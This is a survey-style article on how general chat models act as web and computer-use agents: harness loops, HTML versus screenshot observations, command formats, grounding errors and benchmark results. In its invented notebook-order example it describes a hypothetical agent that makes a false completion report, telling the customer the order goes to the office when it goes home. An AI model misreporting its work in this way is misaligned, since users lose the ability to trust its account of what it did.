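# General chat models operating software without task-specific training: how and why they fail

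## How a chat model is made to operate software

A chat model is a large language model trained, after pretraining on text, to follow instructions and converse. Many chat models also read images. The model produces only text, but a separate program can turn some of that text into clicks and keystrokes. Since 2023, researchers and then companies have used such programs to let chat models shop online, fill in forms and edit files through the same screens that people use. Researchers call the model and program together a web agent or a computer-use agent. A chat model that operates software from a prompt alone, with no training on the task or the software, is a zero-shot controller.

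### The control loop

The code around the model is called the harness. It takes a user's instruction and captures an observation, which is the description of the current screen that the model will receive. The observation can be the page's HTML, a screenshot, an accessibility tree (the structured text list of controls that browsers and operating systems provide to assistive software such as screen readers), or a mixture. The harness combines the observation, the instruction and a list of permitted commands into a prompt. The model replies with text, usually a little reasoning followed by a command. The harness parses the command, executes it, captures the new screen and prompts the model again, until the model issues a stop command or the harness reaches a step limit. The full record of observations, reasoning and actions in one attempt is called a trajectory.

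*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) includes its full prompt. At each step the model receives the page's accessibility tree, its web address, the open tabs, the objective and the previous action. Every control in the tree has a number. If the "Add to Cart" button is item 1582, the model presses it by writing `click [1582]` after a set phrase that helps the harness find the command. The model ends the attempt with `stop [answer]`, writing "N/A" in the brackets to declare the task impossible.

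Harnesses differ in how they handle a bad command. The harness in *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) catches the error, such as one from clicking a button hidden behind a menu, and adds the error message to the next observation. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) also returned error messages, but counted every retry toward a limit of 15 steps. Zhou and colleagues allowed 30 steps and ended an attempt early after three invalid commands in a row, or when the model repeated one action more than three times on the same observation.

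The commercial versions of 2026 keep the same loop with two changes. In OpenAI's *Computer use* guide and Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation, the model can return several actions at once, which the harness runs in order before sending back a new screen. Instead of using a stop command, the model ends the loop by replying without requesting another action, so an ordinary sentence is enough to end the attempt.

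Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, give a compact notation for all this:

*a*ₜ = π(*s*ₜ, *T*, {*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁})

Here *T* is the task, *s*ₜ is the observation at step *t*, and π is the controller, which maps these and the earlier actions to the next action *a*ₜ. Each action is a triple (*e*, *o*, *v*): an element on the screen, an operation such as click or type, and a value if the operation needs one, such as the text to type. Zheng and colleagues divide each step into two parts. First, the model describes an action in words ("click Search"). Then grounding turns that description into the exact element or screen coordinates.

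In practice, controllers usually get less information than the formula allows. Zhou and colleagues passed on only the latest action. He and colleagues kept every earlier thought and action but only the three most recent screens, because they found that too many old pages could confuse the model. In *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) kept the last three observations and actions. The observation also shows only part of the software's state. For example, a shop's server holds the basket, the saved addresses and the mailing list whether or not the current page displays them.

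### An order for two notebooks

In an invented example, a controller on an office-supply site is told to "order two blue A5 notebooks under £5 each, deliver them to the office, and do not join the newsletter." The customer has two saved addresses, and the site preselects the home address and ticks the newsletter box by default. A faultless trajectory might run like this.

| Step | Screen | Element | Operation | Value |
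|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Front page | Search box | Type | blue A5 notebook |
| 2 | Search results | Link to a blue A5 notebook at £4.50 | Click | |
| 3 | Product page | Quantity box, showing 1 | Type | 2 |
| 4 | Product page | "Add to basket" button | Click | |
| 5 | Product page, two items in basket | "Checkout" link | Click | |
| 6 | Checkout | Address menu, showing "Home" | Select | Office |
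| 7 | Checkout | Newsletter box, ticked | Click | |
| 8 | Checkout | "Place order" button | Click | |
| 9 | Confirmation | | Stop | Message to the customer |

Something can go wrong at each stage of the loop. If the harness passes on only the visible part of the checkout page and the newsletter box is further down, the observation omits the control that the last part of the instruction refers to. At step 2, the model may describe the right notebook but give the number of the A4 pad listed beside it, which is a grounding error. The reply may also contain sensible reasoning but no command that the harness can parse. When labelling failures by hand, He et al. (2024) grouped such replies with attempts that the model ended while reporting that the task was unfinished. This category made up 9% of the labelled failures.

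A constraint is a condition in the instruction that the result or the method must meet. This order has six: the number, the colour, the size, the price limit, the address and the newsletter. Steps 6 and 7 are needed only to meet constraints. A controller that skips both still reaches a confirmation page, so the order appears to have succeeded.

If the shop ignores clicks on "Add to basket" until the customer picks ruled or plain paper, the page doesn't change, and a model that keeps clicking has fallen into no-op repetition. A controller that stops at step 5, with the notebooks in the basket and no order placed, shows premature termination. If it sends the order to the home address but tells the customer that the notebooks are going to the office, it has made a false completion report. This last failure probably causes the customer the most trouble, because they have no reason to check the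 order until the parcel arrives at the wrong address.

### What conversation trains, and what software demands

Developers turn a pretrained language model into a chat model largely by instruction tuning. They collect instructions paired with good responses and fine-tune the model to produce similar responses. They then commonly gather judgements of which of several answers is better, and use reinforcement learning to make the preferred kind more likely. In its basic form, this training teaches the model to reply to a person. A good reply addresses what the person has just asked, can be worded in many ways, and is read by someone who can object to it.

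Operating software keeps all the demands on understanding and adds several more. The notebook order takes nine replies, each of which depends on the screen that the previous one produced. The commands must be exact, even in details that don't matter in conversation. In the format of Zhou and colleagues, for instance, the harness presses Enter after typing unless the command ends in a 0, so a controller that leaves off the 0 in the quantity box at step 3 may submit a form that it should only have filled in. The customer declines the newsletter once, at the start, and when the page shows a ticked box seven steps later, nobody is there to point out that it should be cleared.

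Zhou and colleagues suspected that this mismatch explained some of GPT-4's behavior, such as settling for the first relevant-looking information on a page or overlooking text it had already typed into a box. They reasoned that dialogue training rewards acting on what is immediately in view, which discourages exploration. Small differences in wording also seldom matter in a conversation, so they thought the model learns to pass over small differences in an observation. Their hypothesis is plausible, but the study cannot separate the effect of dialogue training from a lack of ability, because it compared three finished models and had no version of any of them without that training.

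Since about 2024, developers have given the leading chat models some interface training, which is fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on examples of operating software. Current products reflect this change. OpenAI used to offer a separate model for computer use but shut it down on July 23, 2026, according to *OpenAI Computer Use Integration*, a guide from Browserless, a company that hosts browsers for automated work. The guide now uses a general model, gpt-6.1-sol, with a computer tool attached. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, likewise lists desktop and browser toolsets as generally available on the newer Claude models.

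### What "zero-shot" has meant

The meaning of "zero-shot" has shifted, and it was never very precise. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection*, used it for an agent that needs no expert traces (recordings of someone doing the task correctly), in contrast to few-shot systems, which put such recordings in the prompt. Assouel, Marty and colleagues (2023), in *The Unsolved Challenges of LLMs as Generalist Web Agents*, made the same distinction, based on whether an agent relies on prior human demonstrations.

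Li and colleagues' agent received no demonstrations, but it could try a task up to five times. After a failed attempt, the harness gave the model the outcome, prompted it to find the mistake, and blocked clicks that had already failed at that point. The researchers had also designed their prompts on other random variants of the same tasks. On 11 tasks that span several screens, the agent's success rate was 73.5% on the first attempt and 87.3% with up to five. The first-attempt rate is the relevant one for a user who wants an order placed only once.

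Other studies from the period prompt a chat model without training it but still include worked examples. Zhou and colleagues put two in their main prompts, one reading a price off a shop page and one searching a map, so they called their agents few-shot. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 three worked examples. A small language model, fine-tuned on the study's own data, first narrowed each page to the 50 most promising elements. Zheng and colleagues reused that ranking model for two of their three grounding methods. Such a system therefore has some training on the websites, even though its chat model has none.

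Xie and colleagues first tried worked examples and got a success rate of 2.79% from screenshots alone. They then replaced the examples with the last three turns of the current attempt. They attributed the poor result to the missing history and the changed prompt format, so it is weak evidence against the examples themselves.

In work on current models, "zero-shot" usually means that the model was not trained on the particular site or task and that the prompt contains no demonstration of it. The term no longer implies that the model has had no training in using interfaces. Outsiders often can't check even the narrower claim, because they seldom know which websites a company's interface training covered.

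### The test beds and the two success rates

Most of the evidence comes from five collections of tasks. MiniWoB and its extension, MiniWoB++, consist of small synthetic pages on which the controller ticks boxes, opens tabs or fills in a short form. BrowserGym includes 125 of these kinds of task, with a suggested limit of ten steps. For Mind2Web, which uses real websites, Deng and colleagues recorded people carrying out 2,350 tasks on 137 sites, with an average of 7.3 actions per task, and saved the pages they visited. By their count, a MiniWoB++ page has about 28 elements and a Mind2Web page has 1,135. The controller cannot leave the recorded path in Mind2Web because only the pages on that path were saved.

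WebArena again lets the controller navigate freely, using working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a software-development site and a shop's back office. It has 812 tasks and checks whether the controller gave the right answer or made the right change. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon and Google Flights. Either people or GPT-4V judge the results, and GPT-4V agreed with people 85.3% of the time. OSWorld covers a whole Ubuntu desktop, with 369 tasks in browsers, spreadsheets, image editors and combinations of programs, and scripts check the resulting files and settings. In the original 2024 study, the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks, compared with 72.36% for people. Newer models have since largely closed that gap.

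Results on these collections are reported using one of two measures. One is the step success rate, the share of steps at which both the element and the operation match a reference. Both must match because most recorded actions are clicks. *Ponder & Press* (2024) reports that a controller that always answers "click" scores over 80% on Mind2Web's operation measure. Deng and colleagues supply the correct earlier actions at every step, so the step success rate measures how often a controller gets a step right when all the earlier steps were right.

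In WebArena, WebVoyager and OSWorld, the task success rate is the share of whole tasks that end in the required state or answer. Mind2Web's original task success rate is stricter, since every step must match the recording. If the recording used the search box, a controller that found the notebook through a category menu would fail the task, even if it placed the correct order.

Step success and task success can differ widely. In the original Mind2Web study, the strongest fine-tuned model got 52.0% of steps right on new tasks from websites in its training data, but completed only 5.2% of the tasks. GPT-4, which was tested on only 50 tasks because of the cost, got 36.2% of steps right and completed one task (2.0%). *AgentBench* (2023), which included Mind2Web among its tests, used step success as its main web-browsing measure because even the best models completed less than 10% of the tasks.

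Much of the gap arises because the success rates of individual steps multiply. If a controller gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it gets *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*. For the nine replies of the notebook order, 90% per step gives a 39% chance of a correct order, and 99% gives 91%. Independence is an approximation. A 52% success rate per step over seven steps predicts that about 1% of tasks will be fully correct, but Deng and colleagues measured 5.2%, presumably because correct steps are concentrated in short or easy tasks. On a live site the controller can also repair a mistake, but scoring against a recording doesn't count such repairs.

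Scores on the same benchmark can measure different things. *Design Space for Scaling Continuous Memory in Multimodal Computer-Use Agents* (2025) used Mind2Web, WebVoyager and OSWorld, but for the first two, a vision-language model judged from the screenshots whether the controller had completed the task. The study's Mind2Web percentages are therefore task success rates as judged by a model, and they cannot be compared with the 5.2% from 2023 to measure progress.

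## What the model is shown and which commands it can give

The newsletter box on the notebook shop's checkout page can reach the model in three forms. In the page's HTML, the code a browser uses to draw the page, it might be `<input type="checkbox" id="nl" checked>`, with the words "Send me offers" in a separate tag nearby. In an accessibility tree, it might be the single line `[212] checkbox 'Send me offers' checked`. In a screenshot, it is a small ticked square next to the words. All three forms show that the box is ticked, but they differ in what they leave out and how much else the model has to read.

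### HTML, accessibility trees and screenshots

HTML is the most complete of the text forms. It usually includes the parts of the page below the visible area, the options inside closed menus and the link addresses, but most of it is layout and styling irrelevant to the task. Zheng and colleagues describe a page with 423 elements whose HTML takes up 186,490 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and that companies charge for. A screenshot of the same page takes up 1,445. This 129-fold difference is larger than usual. On the study's test pages, the HTML averages between 91,000 and 123,000 tokens and the screenshot between 4,200 and 4,700, a ratio of about 21 to 30. The text counts come from GPT-2's 2019 tokenizer, which gives higher counts than newer ones because it splits code into smaller pieces.

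Pages in business software can be even longer. *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) presents 33 tasks on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for IT requests, staff records and similar work. The ServiceNow pages contained between 40,000 and 500,000 tokens of HTML, even without scripts, styles and empty elements. Many current models accept texts of that length, but the harness sends a new observation at every step. At 120,000 tokens per page, the model would have to read more than a million tokens to produce the nine replies of the notebook order.

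Harnesses therefore usually shorten the HTML. In the MiniWoB experiments of *WebWISE* (2023), a filtered list of elements worked better than a fuller description of the page, so trimming can improve the model's performance as well as cut the cost. Trimming can also remove something the task needs. A filter that ranks elements by their relevance to buying notebooks may well discard the newsletter box, and then the model's input no longer shows that there is a box to clear.

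An accessibility tree gives the type, label and state of each control and drops most of the styling. Assouel and colleagues found on MiniWoB that using the tree lowered performance somewhat but saved money, especially on larger pages. The tree can leave out controls, because it contains only what the software's developers have exposed. *The Impact of Element Ordering on LM Agent Performance* (Chi, Talwalkar and Donahue, 2024) gives the example of Godot, a program for making games, whose tree lists only the buttons for closing, minimizing and enlarging the window.

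A screenshot preserves the layout, the pictures and anything a program draws for itself, including Godot's controls. It omits whatever is off the screen or inside a closed menu, and the model has to read every word and number from pixels. Chi and colleagues measured what each form of observation contributed by removing parts of the observation in turn. They used a little over 50 easy tasks from VisualWebArena, an extension of WebArena with tasks that involve images. Their screenshots had boxes around the controls, numbered to match the text list.

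| What the model received | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| Text list, screenshot and numbered boxes | 64.2% | 74.1% |
| Text list only | 46.3% | 38.9% |
| Screenshot and numbered boxes only | 3.7% | 38.9% |

GPT-4V and Gemini both did best when given all the inputs. GPT-4V completed as many tasks from the picture alone as from the text alone, while Gemini completed almost none from the picture. Chi and colleagues' conclusion that agents on websites and desktops still needed text no longer holds, though it was fair for the models of 2024. In *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only screenshots, and it completed 59.1% of 440 desktop tasks.

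### The order of the list

A model reads a list from beginning to end, so the harness has to put the controls in some order. VisualWebArena's standard agent lists them in the order of the page's structure, with each container directly before its contents, so the name, price and "Add to basket" button of one product usually appear together.

When Chi and colleagues randomly shuffled the list and left the rest of the observation unchanged, Gemini's success rate fell from 64.0% to 37.0%. Deleting all the page's text except the image descriptions lowered it about as much, to 35.2%. Shuffling lowered GPT-4V's rate from 74.1% to either 44.4% or 37.0%, since the paper gives both figures for the same condition. The task set is so small that this discrepancy amounts to four tasks.

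The exact size of the effect is also uncertain because the researchers selected tasks that the standard agent had already solved with the standard order, which favors that order. The direction of the effect is better supported, because it recurred in OmniACT, a collection of tasks on single screenshots of websites and desktop programs. For these tasks, the researchers trained a separate program to detect the controls in the screenshots. A random order was the worst of three for all the models they tried, scoring about 5 to 8 points below the best order.

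Chi and colleagues also ordered the list of controls by their positions on the screen. On VisualWebArena, GPT-4V completed 53.7% of tasks when the list ran left to right and top to bottom. It completed 61.1% when the list was ordered with t-SNE, a statistical method used here to keep controls that are close on the screen close in the list. Neither order worked as well as the one from the page's own structure. They had noticed in the trajectories that agents used neighboring items in the list as clues to what a control did. If the list for a page of search results is shuffled, it may contain ten identical "Add to basket" buttons, none of them next to its product.

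### Numbers, coordinates, keys and code

The model's commands can take as many forms as its observations. Here are four ways to clear the newsletter box.

| Form | Example | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Element number | `click [212]` | The box is in the numbered list |
| Coordinates | `click(412, 688)` | The model judges the position correctly |
| Keystrokes | Tab until the box is active, then Space | The model knows which control is active |
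| Generated code | `page.get_by_label("Send me offers").uncheck()` | The label in the code matches the page |

When the model gives an element number, the harness finds the control on the screen. Coordinates need no list of elements, so they work in programs such as Godot, but the harness accepts any point on the screen. If the model aims slightly too low, the harness clicks there and reports no error, whereas it can reject a number that isn't in the list. Code can specify a result instead of a gesture, so the `uncheck` command leaves an empty box alone, while any of the other three would tick it.

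Early comparisons of these forms gave mixed results. On OmniACT, Chi and colleagues scored Gemini 1.5 on whether it chose both the right operation and the right target. It scored 22.3 with commands that identified targets by number and 16.5 when it had to write code containing screen coordinates. The test therefore compared ways of identifying the target as much as it compared commands with code.

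Assouel and colleagues varied the command format, the observation and the model on MiniWoB, and found that how well a command format worked depended notably on the model. An earlier abstract of the study, titled *The Unsolved Challenges of LLMs in Open-Ended Web Tasks*, had instead named code as the most effective format. A ranking of models that all have to use the same command format therefore partly reflects which models that format suits.

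Code has since become a practical choice. In Microsoft's Webwright harness, the model works from a terminal and controls the browser by writing code for Playwright, a standard browser-automation library. One reply can contain a series of clicks and entries. The harness is only about 1,000 lines long, and it achieved the best results at the time on two collections of web tasks, Odysseys and Online-Mind2Web. With GPT-5.4, a task cost $2.37 on average. A finished script can also be saved and run again with different inputs, so a second notebook order might need little new reasoning.

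Designers also have to decide how much a single command should do. In the MiniWoB agent of Li and colleagues, the model writes `enter "text" to id=10`, and the harness turns this into a click followed by one key press per character. *LoWAgent* (2026), a benchmark of websites in several languages, lets the agent fill in and submit an entire form with one command. On the notebook site, the address, the newsletter box and the final button would then take one reply instead of three. The model would have fewer chances to make a mistake, but it would not see the completed form before submitting it.

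Some operations may have no suitable command. Moving a slider usually takes a drag or the arrow keys, for example, but Zheng and colleagues list only click, type and select as the main operations in Mind2Web. In a long task, a missing command might look like poor planning. *WebSuite* (2024) tests agents on a taxonomy of web actions to find out why they fail, instead of recording only whether they finish a task.

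### Replies that the harness cannot execute

Suppose the right reply is `click [212]`. The model may leave out the brackets, so the harness cannot parse the command. It may write `click [2120]` when no such element exists. Reusing a number from an earlier screen is especially risky when the numbers follow the order of the list, as they did for Chi and colleagues, because one new item near the top shifts every number below it. The model may also give a command that the element doesn't support, such as typing into a tick box. Or it may write, "You can now untick the newsletter box and place your order," which would be helpful in a conversation but here leaves the box ticked.

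Some harnesses, including the one in *LoWAgent*, return an error message for all such replies so that the model can try to correct itself. In the commercial loops of 2026, the sentence of advice would end the attempt with the customer's basket full but the order not placed.

The best-known early count of such replies comes from *AgentBench* (2023), which tested 27 models in eight environments and sorted the attempts by how they ended. "Invalid Format" meant that the reply did not follow the required format. "Invalid Action" meant that the format was right but the chosen action was not available. The other attempts exceeded the length of text that the model could read, ran out of turns or fell into repetition, or ended normally, though not necessarily with a correct answer.

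| Environment | Ended normally | Invalid Format | Invalid Action | Out of turns or repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web shopping | 54.9% | 17.2% | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| Web browsing (Mind2Web) | 56.6% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| Database queries | 37.9% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| Household text game | 13.1% | 0.0% | 64.1% | 22.1% |

The same models produced all these rows, so the kind of invalid reply depended heavily on the environment. The database environment checked the format strictly and allowed no second try. The output it required was also similar, but not identical, to something the models had probably seen in training, and the researchers thought the models fell back on the version they knew. The household game and the browsing tasks offered many possible actions at each turn, and models often wrote an action that was not among them. Claude 2 scored 61.4 on web shopping, close to the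 top, but 0.0 on web browsing, where its predecessor scored 25.0. Because Claude 2 did so well at shopping, its zero on browsing probably reflects the format more than an inability to understand web pages.

These categories do not separate advice to the user from a misplaced bracket, since both break the format, so it is unclear how often the models of 2023 talked when they should have acted. Malformed commands now matter much less for leading models. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues sorted 80 failed attempts by GPT-5.4 at operating desktop programs, and the format of the commands was not the main cause of any of them.

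### Changing the interface and keeping the model

If some failures come from the interface, a better interface should reduce them without any change to the model. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AgentOccam*, using GPT-4-Turbo on WebArena. In their tests, the original WebArena agent had a success rate of 16.5%. When they changed the commands and observations and used no worked examples, the same model reached 43.1%.

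They first removed the commands for waiting, managing browser tabs and going to a typed address. They also removed hovering and pressing key combinations, because the model used them badly without detailed guidance. They added commands for writing a note, stopping with an answer and returning to the home page. Next they removed scrolling and gave the model the whole page, because it tended to scroll up and down when it did not know what to do.

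Yang and colleagues' remaining changes were to the text shown to the model. An accessibility tree often lists "My Account" twice, once as text and once as a link, so they merged such pairs. They also rewrote tables and lists in a compact notation. From earlier pages, they kept only the items the model had marked as important and the items around them. Two planning commands, `branch` and `prune`, let the model start a new subgoal or abandon one, and the harness then left out the steps that belonged to other subgoals.

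| Version, each adding to the last | Observation tokens per step | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Original WebArena agent | 2,210 | 6.2 |
| Shorter command list | 1,652 | 13.3 |
| No scrolling, whole page shown | 3,376 | 12.7 |
| Compact page text | 2,891 | 12.0 |
| Selected items from earlier pages | 3,051 | 8.6 |
| Planning commands | 2,931 | 9.0 |

The final agent read about a third more text per step than the original one, so a shorter prompt cannot explain the gain. Yang and colleagues say the first change made the model wander less. But attempts also became twice as long with that change, and the number of clicks across all tasks rose from 2,328 to 7,119. Some of the improvement may have come from trying for longer. The first change also removed some things and added others, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the shorter list.

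One change, replaying items from earlier pages, lowered success by 3.2 points on shopping tasks and 6.0 points on forum tasks. The 48 tasks that involve more than one site, where browser tabs would be useful, were the only group in which the new interface brought no gain. The final agent scored 14.6% on them, compared with 16.7% for the original, a difference of one task.

Yang and colleagues also added written strategies from SteP, an earlier agent with instructions tailored to WebArena's sites. Success on shopping tasks rose from 40.6% to 46.5%, but success on forum tasks fell from 61.3% to 50.9%, and the overall rate dropped to 41.1%. In one case, the agent had already found the right forum, but advice to consult the alphabetical list of forums repeatedly led it away.

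Later designs have kept the short command list. *WebNavigator* (2026) gives the model six commands, compared with SteP's 27, many of which were written by hand for particular sites. Six are enough because a pathfinding program in the harness works out the route to a chosen page and performs the clicks. These steps are not shown to the model.

The jump from 16.5% to 43.1% means that GPT-4-Turbo failed at least a quarter of WebArena's tasks because of how the original agent was set up, although it was able to do them. Drouin and colleagues saw a similar but smaller gain with a GPT-4 agent that had richer observations and commands. It scored 25.4% on WebArena, compared with 14.4% in the original study. A model's low score in one harness is therefore weak evidence that it cannot do the task.

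Yang and colleagues explain their gain by arguing that models learn mainly from static text and have seen little that resembles an accessibility tree or a command to hover over element 212. This explanation fits AgentBench's database failures and the finding that the best command format varies from model to model. If one format were simply clearer than the rest, it should work best for every model.

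AgentOccam's changes do not isolate the effect of the mismatch, though, because they also gave the model more of the page, a better memory and a way to plan, all of which might help even a model familiar with the format. Chi and colleagues' shuffled lists have a similar problem, because shuffling also removes the information that page order gives about which label belongs to which button. A clean test would present the same information in a familiar and an unfamiliar notation and change nothing else. A mismatch between interface and training probably causes part of what studies record as model failure, but these experiments cannot show how large a part.

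### Screens and command lines

A more radical change is to do without the screen. *GUI vs. CLI* compares agents that operate programs through screenshots, clicks and keys with agents that type commands. The command-line agents used ready-made operations, called skills, from a project named CLI-Anything. A skill might add a page to a diagram, for example. Both groups received the same 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, with the same starting files and automatic checks of the final state. Neither group could edit the output files directly.

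The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks, and the best command-line agent, GPT-5.5, completed 48.2%. The gap was larger for models tested both ways. GPT-5.4 completed only 24.3% on the command line, and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 55.9% on the screen and 24.3% on the command line. The command-line versions ran inside the companies' coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, so the harness differed as well as the interface.

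Each method suited different tasks. One task was to draw a four-page diagram with named pages, labeled shapes and connecting lines. The command-line agents built it directly with the relevant skills, while the screen agents ran out of steps with most of the diagram still missing. Another task was to add four chapter labels in Audacity, a sound editor. All the screen agents did this through the ordinary menus, but the command-line agents failed because the skills did not reliably create labels in the saved project.

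Zhou, Zhang and colleagues then examined 80 randomly chosen failures of the best agent in each group. Of the screen agent's failures, 61.3% were errors in carrying out the workflow, such as doing things in the wrong order, missing a confirmation or stopping too soon. The other 38.7% were failures to navigate the program or find the right control. Of the command-line agent's failures, 93.8% were gaps in the supplied skills, either because no skill existed for the operation or because a skill did not work as documented. The researchers gave each failure one main label, even when several problems occurred together, and they call the shares a coarse summary. For example, if an agent cannot find a menu because it doesn't know the procedure, either screen label would fit.

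They tested the explanation for the command-line failures by repairing the skills. The original skills could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions in the automatic checks. After repairs to cover all of them, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, well above the best screen agent. The repairs drew on the checks, so 69.3% is an upper bound for these tasks and doesn't predict how the skills would do on new ones. The increase does confirm that missing operations caused many of the failures. But success fell slightly on documents and spreadsheets, and stayed at 35.3% on web tasks.

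A matching test on the screen side had a very different result. The researchers rewrote the instructions for 176 tasks to include the procedure, with menu paths, confirmations and the order of actions. GPT-5.4 finished about a fifth faster, but its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%. If the model had failed mainly because it did not know the procedure, the directions should have raised its success rate much more. The remaining difficulty is probably in carrying out a known procedure on a changing screen, where the model has to hit the right control at every step and keep track of what it has already done.

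## How the model picks the element to act on

Suppose the notebook shop's search results show an A4 pad directly below the right notebook, and the controller opens the page for the pad. Three different mistakes could have caused this wrong click. The model may have chosen the pad, perhaps because it overlooked the size, which is an intention error. It may have chosen the notebook but written the pad's number, which is a naming error. If the harness takes coordinates, the model may have chosen the notebook but given a point slightly too low, which is a coordinate error. Naming and coordinate errors are both failures of grounding.

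Clearer labels on the screenshot could prevent a naming error, but they wouldn't help if the model had wrongly inferred that the customer wants A4 paper. The click alone doesn't show what the model was trying to do, so some researchers have the model describe its action in words before it picks an element.

### SeeAct and its four ways of grounding

Zheng and colleagues built their controller, SeeAct, around this separation. At each step, GPT-4V received a screenshot, the task and its earlier actions, but no HTML. The researchers prompted it to identify the page, review its previous actions, check the screenshot for their effects, and then describe the next action and the position of the element. They compared four ways of getting from that description to an element.

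In the first method, the model also wrote down the element's type and exact text, such as a button reading "Find Your Truck" on a rental site. The harness searched the page's code for a match, and if it found several, it asked the model to choose. In the multiple-choice method, the ranking model trained on Mind2Web picked 50 candidates, and the harness listed them as lettered options, 17 at a time, with an extra option for "none of these". In the numbered-box method, the harness drew a box around each candidate on the screenshot, with a number at the bottom left, and the model replied with a number, or with "NA" if its target had no box. In the last method, human annotators read the model's description and picked the element it seemed to describe.

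The test used 30 tasks from each of Mind2Web's three test sets, and the table gives the step success rates.

| Grounding method | New tasks on familiar sites | New sites | New subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type and text of the element | 16.1% | 12.1% | 19.0% |
| Numbered boxes | 20.3% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| Multiple choice | 39.1% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| Human | 61.9% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

The samples are small. On the full test sets, multiple choice scored 40.2%, 32.4% and 36.8%, so the 30 tasks from new subject areas were probably easier than average.

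Human grounding, in which a person carries out the action the model describes, beat multiple choice by 20 to 32 points. This is the basis for the claim that grounding was the bottleneck. But 35% to 38% of steps still failed with human grounding, and in most of these the model meant a different element from the recorded one. On new sites, the 35 points still lost with human grounding were about as many as the 32 it gained over multiple choice. The 35-point loss overstates the model's intention errors, because Mind2Web accepts only one action at each step and counts sensible alternatives as wrong.

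The three automatic methods had different weaknesses. Searching by type and text fails when an element has no text, or when the text belongs to a neighboring element, as with the newsletter box, where "Send me offers" is in a separate tag. Multiple choice fails when several elements have the same HTML. Zheng and colleagues show a page with several identical "Schedule" buttons and report that the model tends to choose the first option that seems to fit.

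### Numbered boxes and look-alike controls

Numbered-box prompting, which researchers call set-of-mark prompting, had worked well on photographs, where the objects are few and distinct, but a web page can have dozens of small, tightly packed controls. Zheng and colleagues sampled 100 steps on which GPT-4V had described the right action but given the wrong number. In 54% of them, the target had no box or no number, and the model made up a label when it should have answered "NA". In the other 46%, it found the right box but gave the number of another one, often a neighbor.

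More than half of these errors therefore began with a gap in the harness's labels. Answering "NA" would still have failed the step in this test, but on a live site the harness could then offer other candidates. An invented number may cause a click on an unrelated control.

Label style also had some effect. A separate comparison tested numbers, single letters and pairs of letters, each in two positions. Step success ranged from 17.2% for single letters at the bottom left to 24.3% for numbers in the same place. Even the best style did much worse than multiple choice did in the main test.

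WebVoyager (He et al.) got better results from numbered boxes than SeeAct did. Its harness used a fixed set of rules, with no ranking model, to box most of the interactive elements in a window of 1024 by 768 pixels. It also listed each element's type and text, so the model could check a box's number against the words. With GPT-4V, this setup completed 59.1% of the WebVoyager tasks, compared with 40.1% for GPT-4 with only an accessibility tree. The list probably explains part of the difference from SeeAct, since WebVoyager reports that adding the elements' text reduced mix-ups in crowded areas. On 50 of SeeAct's live test tasks, though, WebVoyager completed only two more than the best automatic version of SeeAct (30% compared with 26%).

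He et al. saw their controller confuse adjacent elements and misread calendar dates as labels. Suppose the notebook shop asks for a delivery date, and the harness puts the label 37 on the cell for the 14th and the label 14 on a link in the site's menu. Both numbers are visible in the screenshot, so a model trying to select the 14th may write `click [14]`. The harness then opens the menu link without reporting an error.

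Visual grounding problems were the main reason for 24.8% of the hand-labelled failures. This category also includes misreading phonetic symbols and missing changes on the screen, so choosing the wrong element accounts for only some of these failures. Labelling elements with letters instead of numbers would avoid confusion with calendar dates, but letters did worse than numbers in SeeAct's comparison. Dropping the screenshot would also be a poor solution. On Booking and Google Flights, where tasks depend on calendars, the version with only an accessibility tree completed 2.3% and 7.1% of tasks respectively, compared with 43.2% and 59.5% for the version with boxes.

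### Grounding, planning or execution?

Shlomov, Wiesel and colleagues (2024) used the same dataset as Zheng and colleagues, Mind2Web, but reached the opposite conclusion in *From Grounding to Planning*. They tested grounding by giving the model the operation and the name of the recorded element, as in "click Submit", so that it only had to find the element. GPT-4o succeeded on 703 of 777 steps, or 90.4%. About half of the errors came from faults in the dataset, such as an instruction to click on "5" with no indication of which 5.

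For the same 703 steps, they then gave GPT-4o the overall task instead of the element's name. It chose the recorded element 47.4% of the time, or 49.1% after they improved the ranking of candidates. Adding the screenshot to the text raised accuracy from 40.7% to 47.4%, but in the first test it had raised the grounding score only from 88.3% to 90.4%. On web pages, seeing the layout seems to help a model more in deciding what to click than in finding a control it can already name.

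In another version of the test, the researchers always included the recorded element among the candidates. GPT-4o picked it 86% of the time from two candidates, 75% from five and 58% from 50. The researchers considered 86% low for a choice between two and concluded that planning, by which they meant choosing the next element, was the main bottleneck. But the other candidate may sometimes have been reasonable too. If a shopper wants black shoes in size 10, either filter can come first, but the recording contains only one order.

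The 90.4% also has a weakness. Shlomov and colleagues started with 1,000 random steps and removed 223 that had corrupted records, nameless elements or duplicates that could not be told apart by name. They reasoned that people couldn't have found the right element in these cases either. Removing them is fair for a test based on names, but nameless and duplicate elements were exactly what had caused problems for SeeAct. If all the removed steps counted as failures, the grounding rate would be 70.3%.

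Their planning test also involved some grounding, because the model had to reply with an element's number. They had shown that the model could find each of these elements when given its name, but not that it could do so from its own idea of what to click. Longer lists might have lowered accuracy by adding plausible wrong choices, or by making the right number harder to find.

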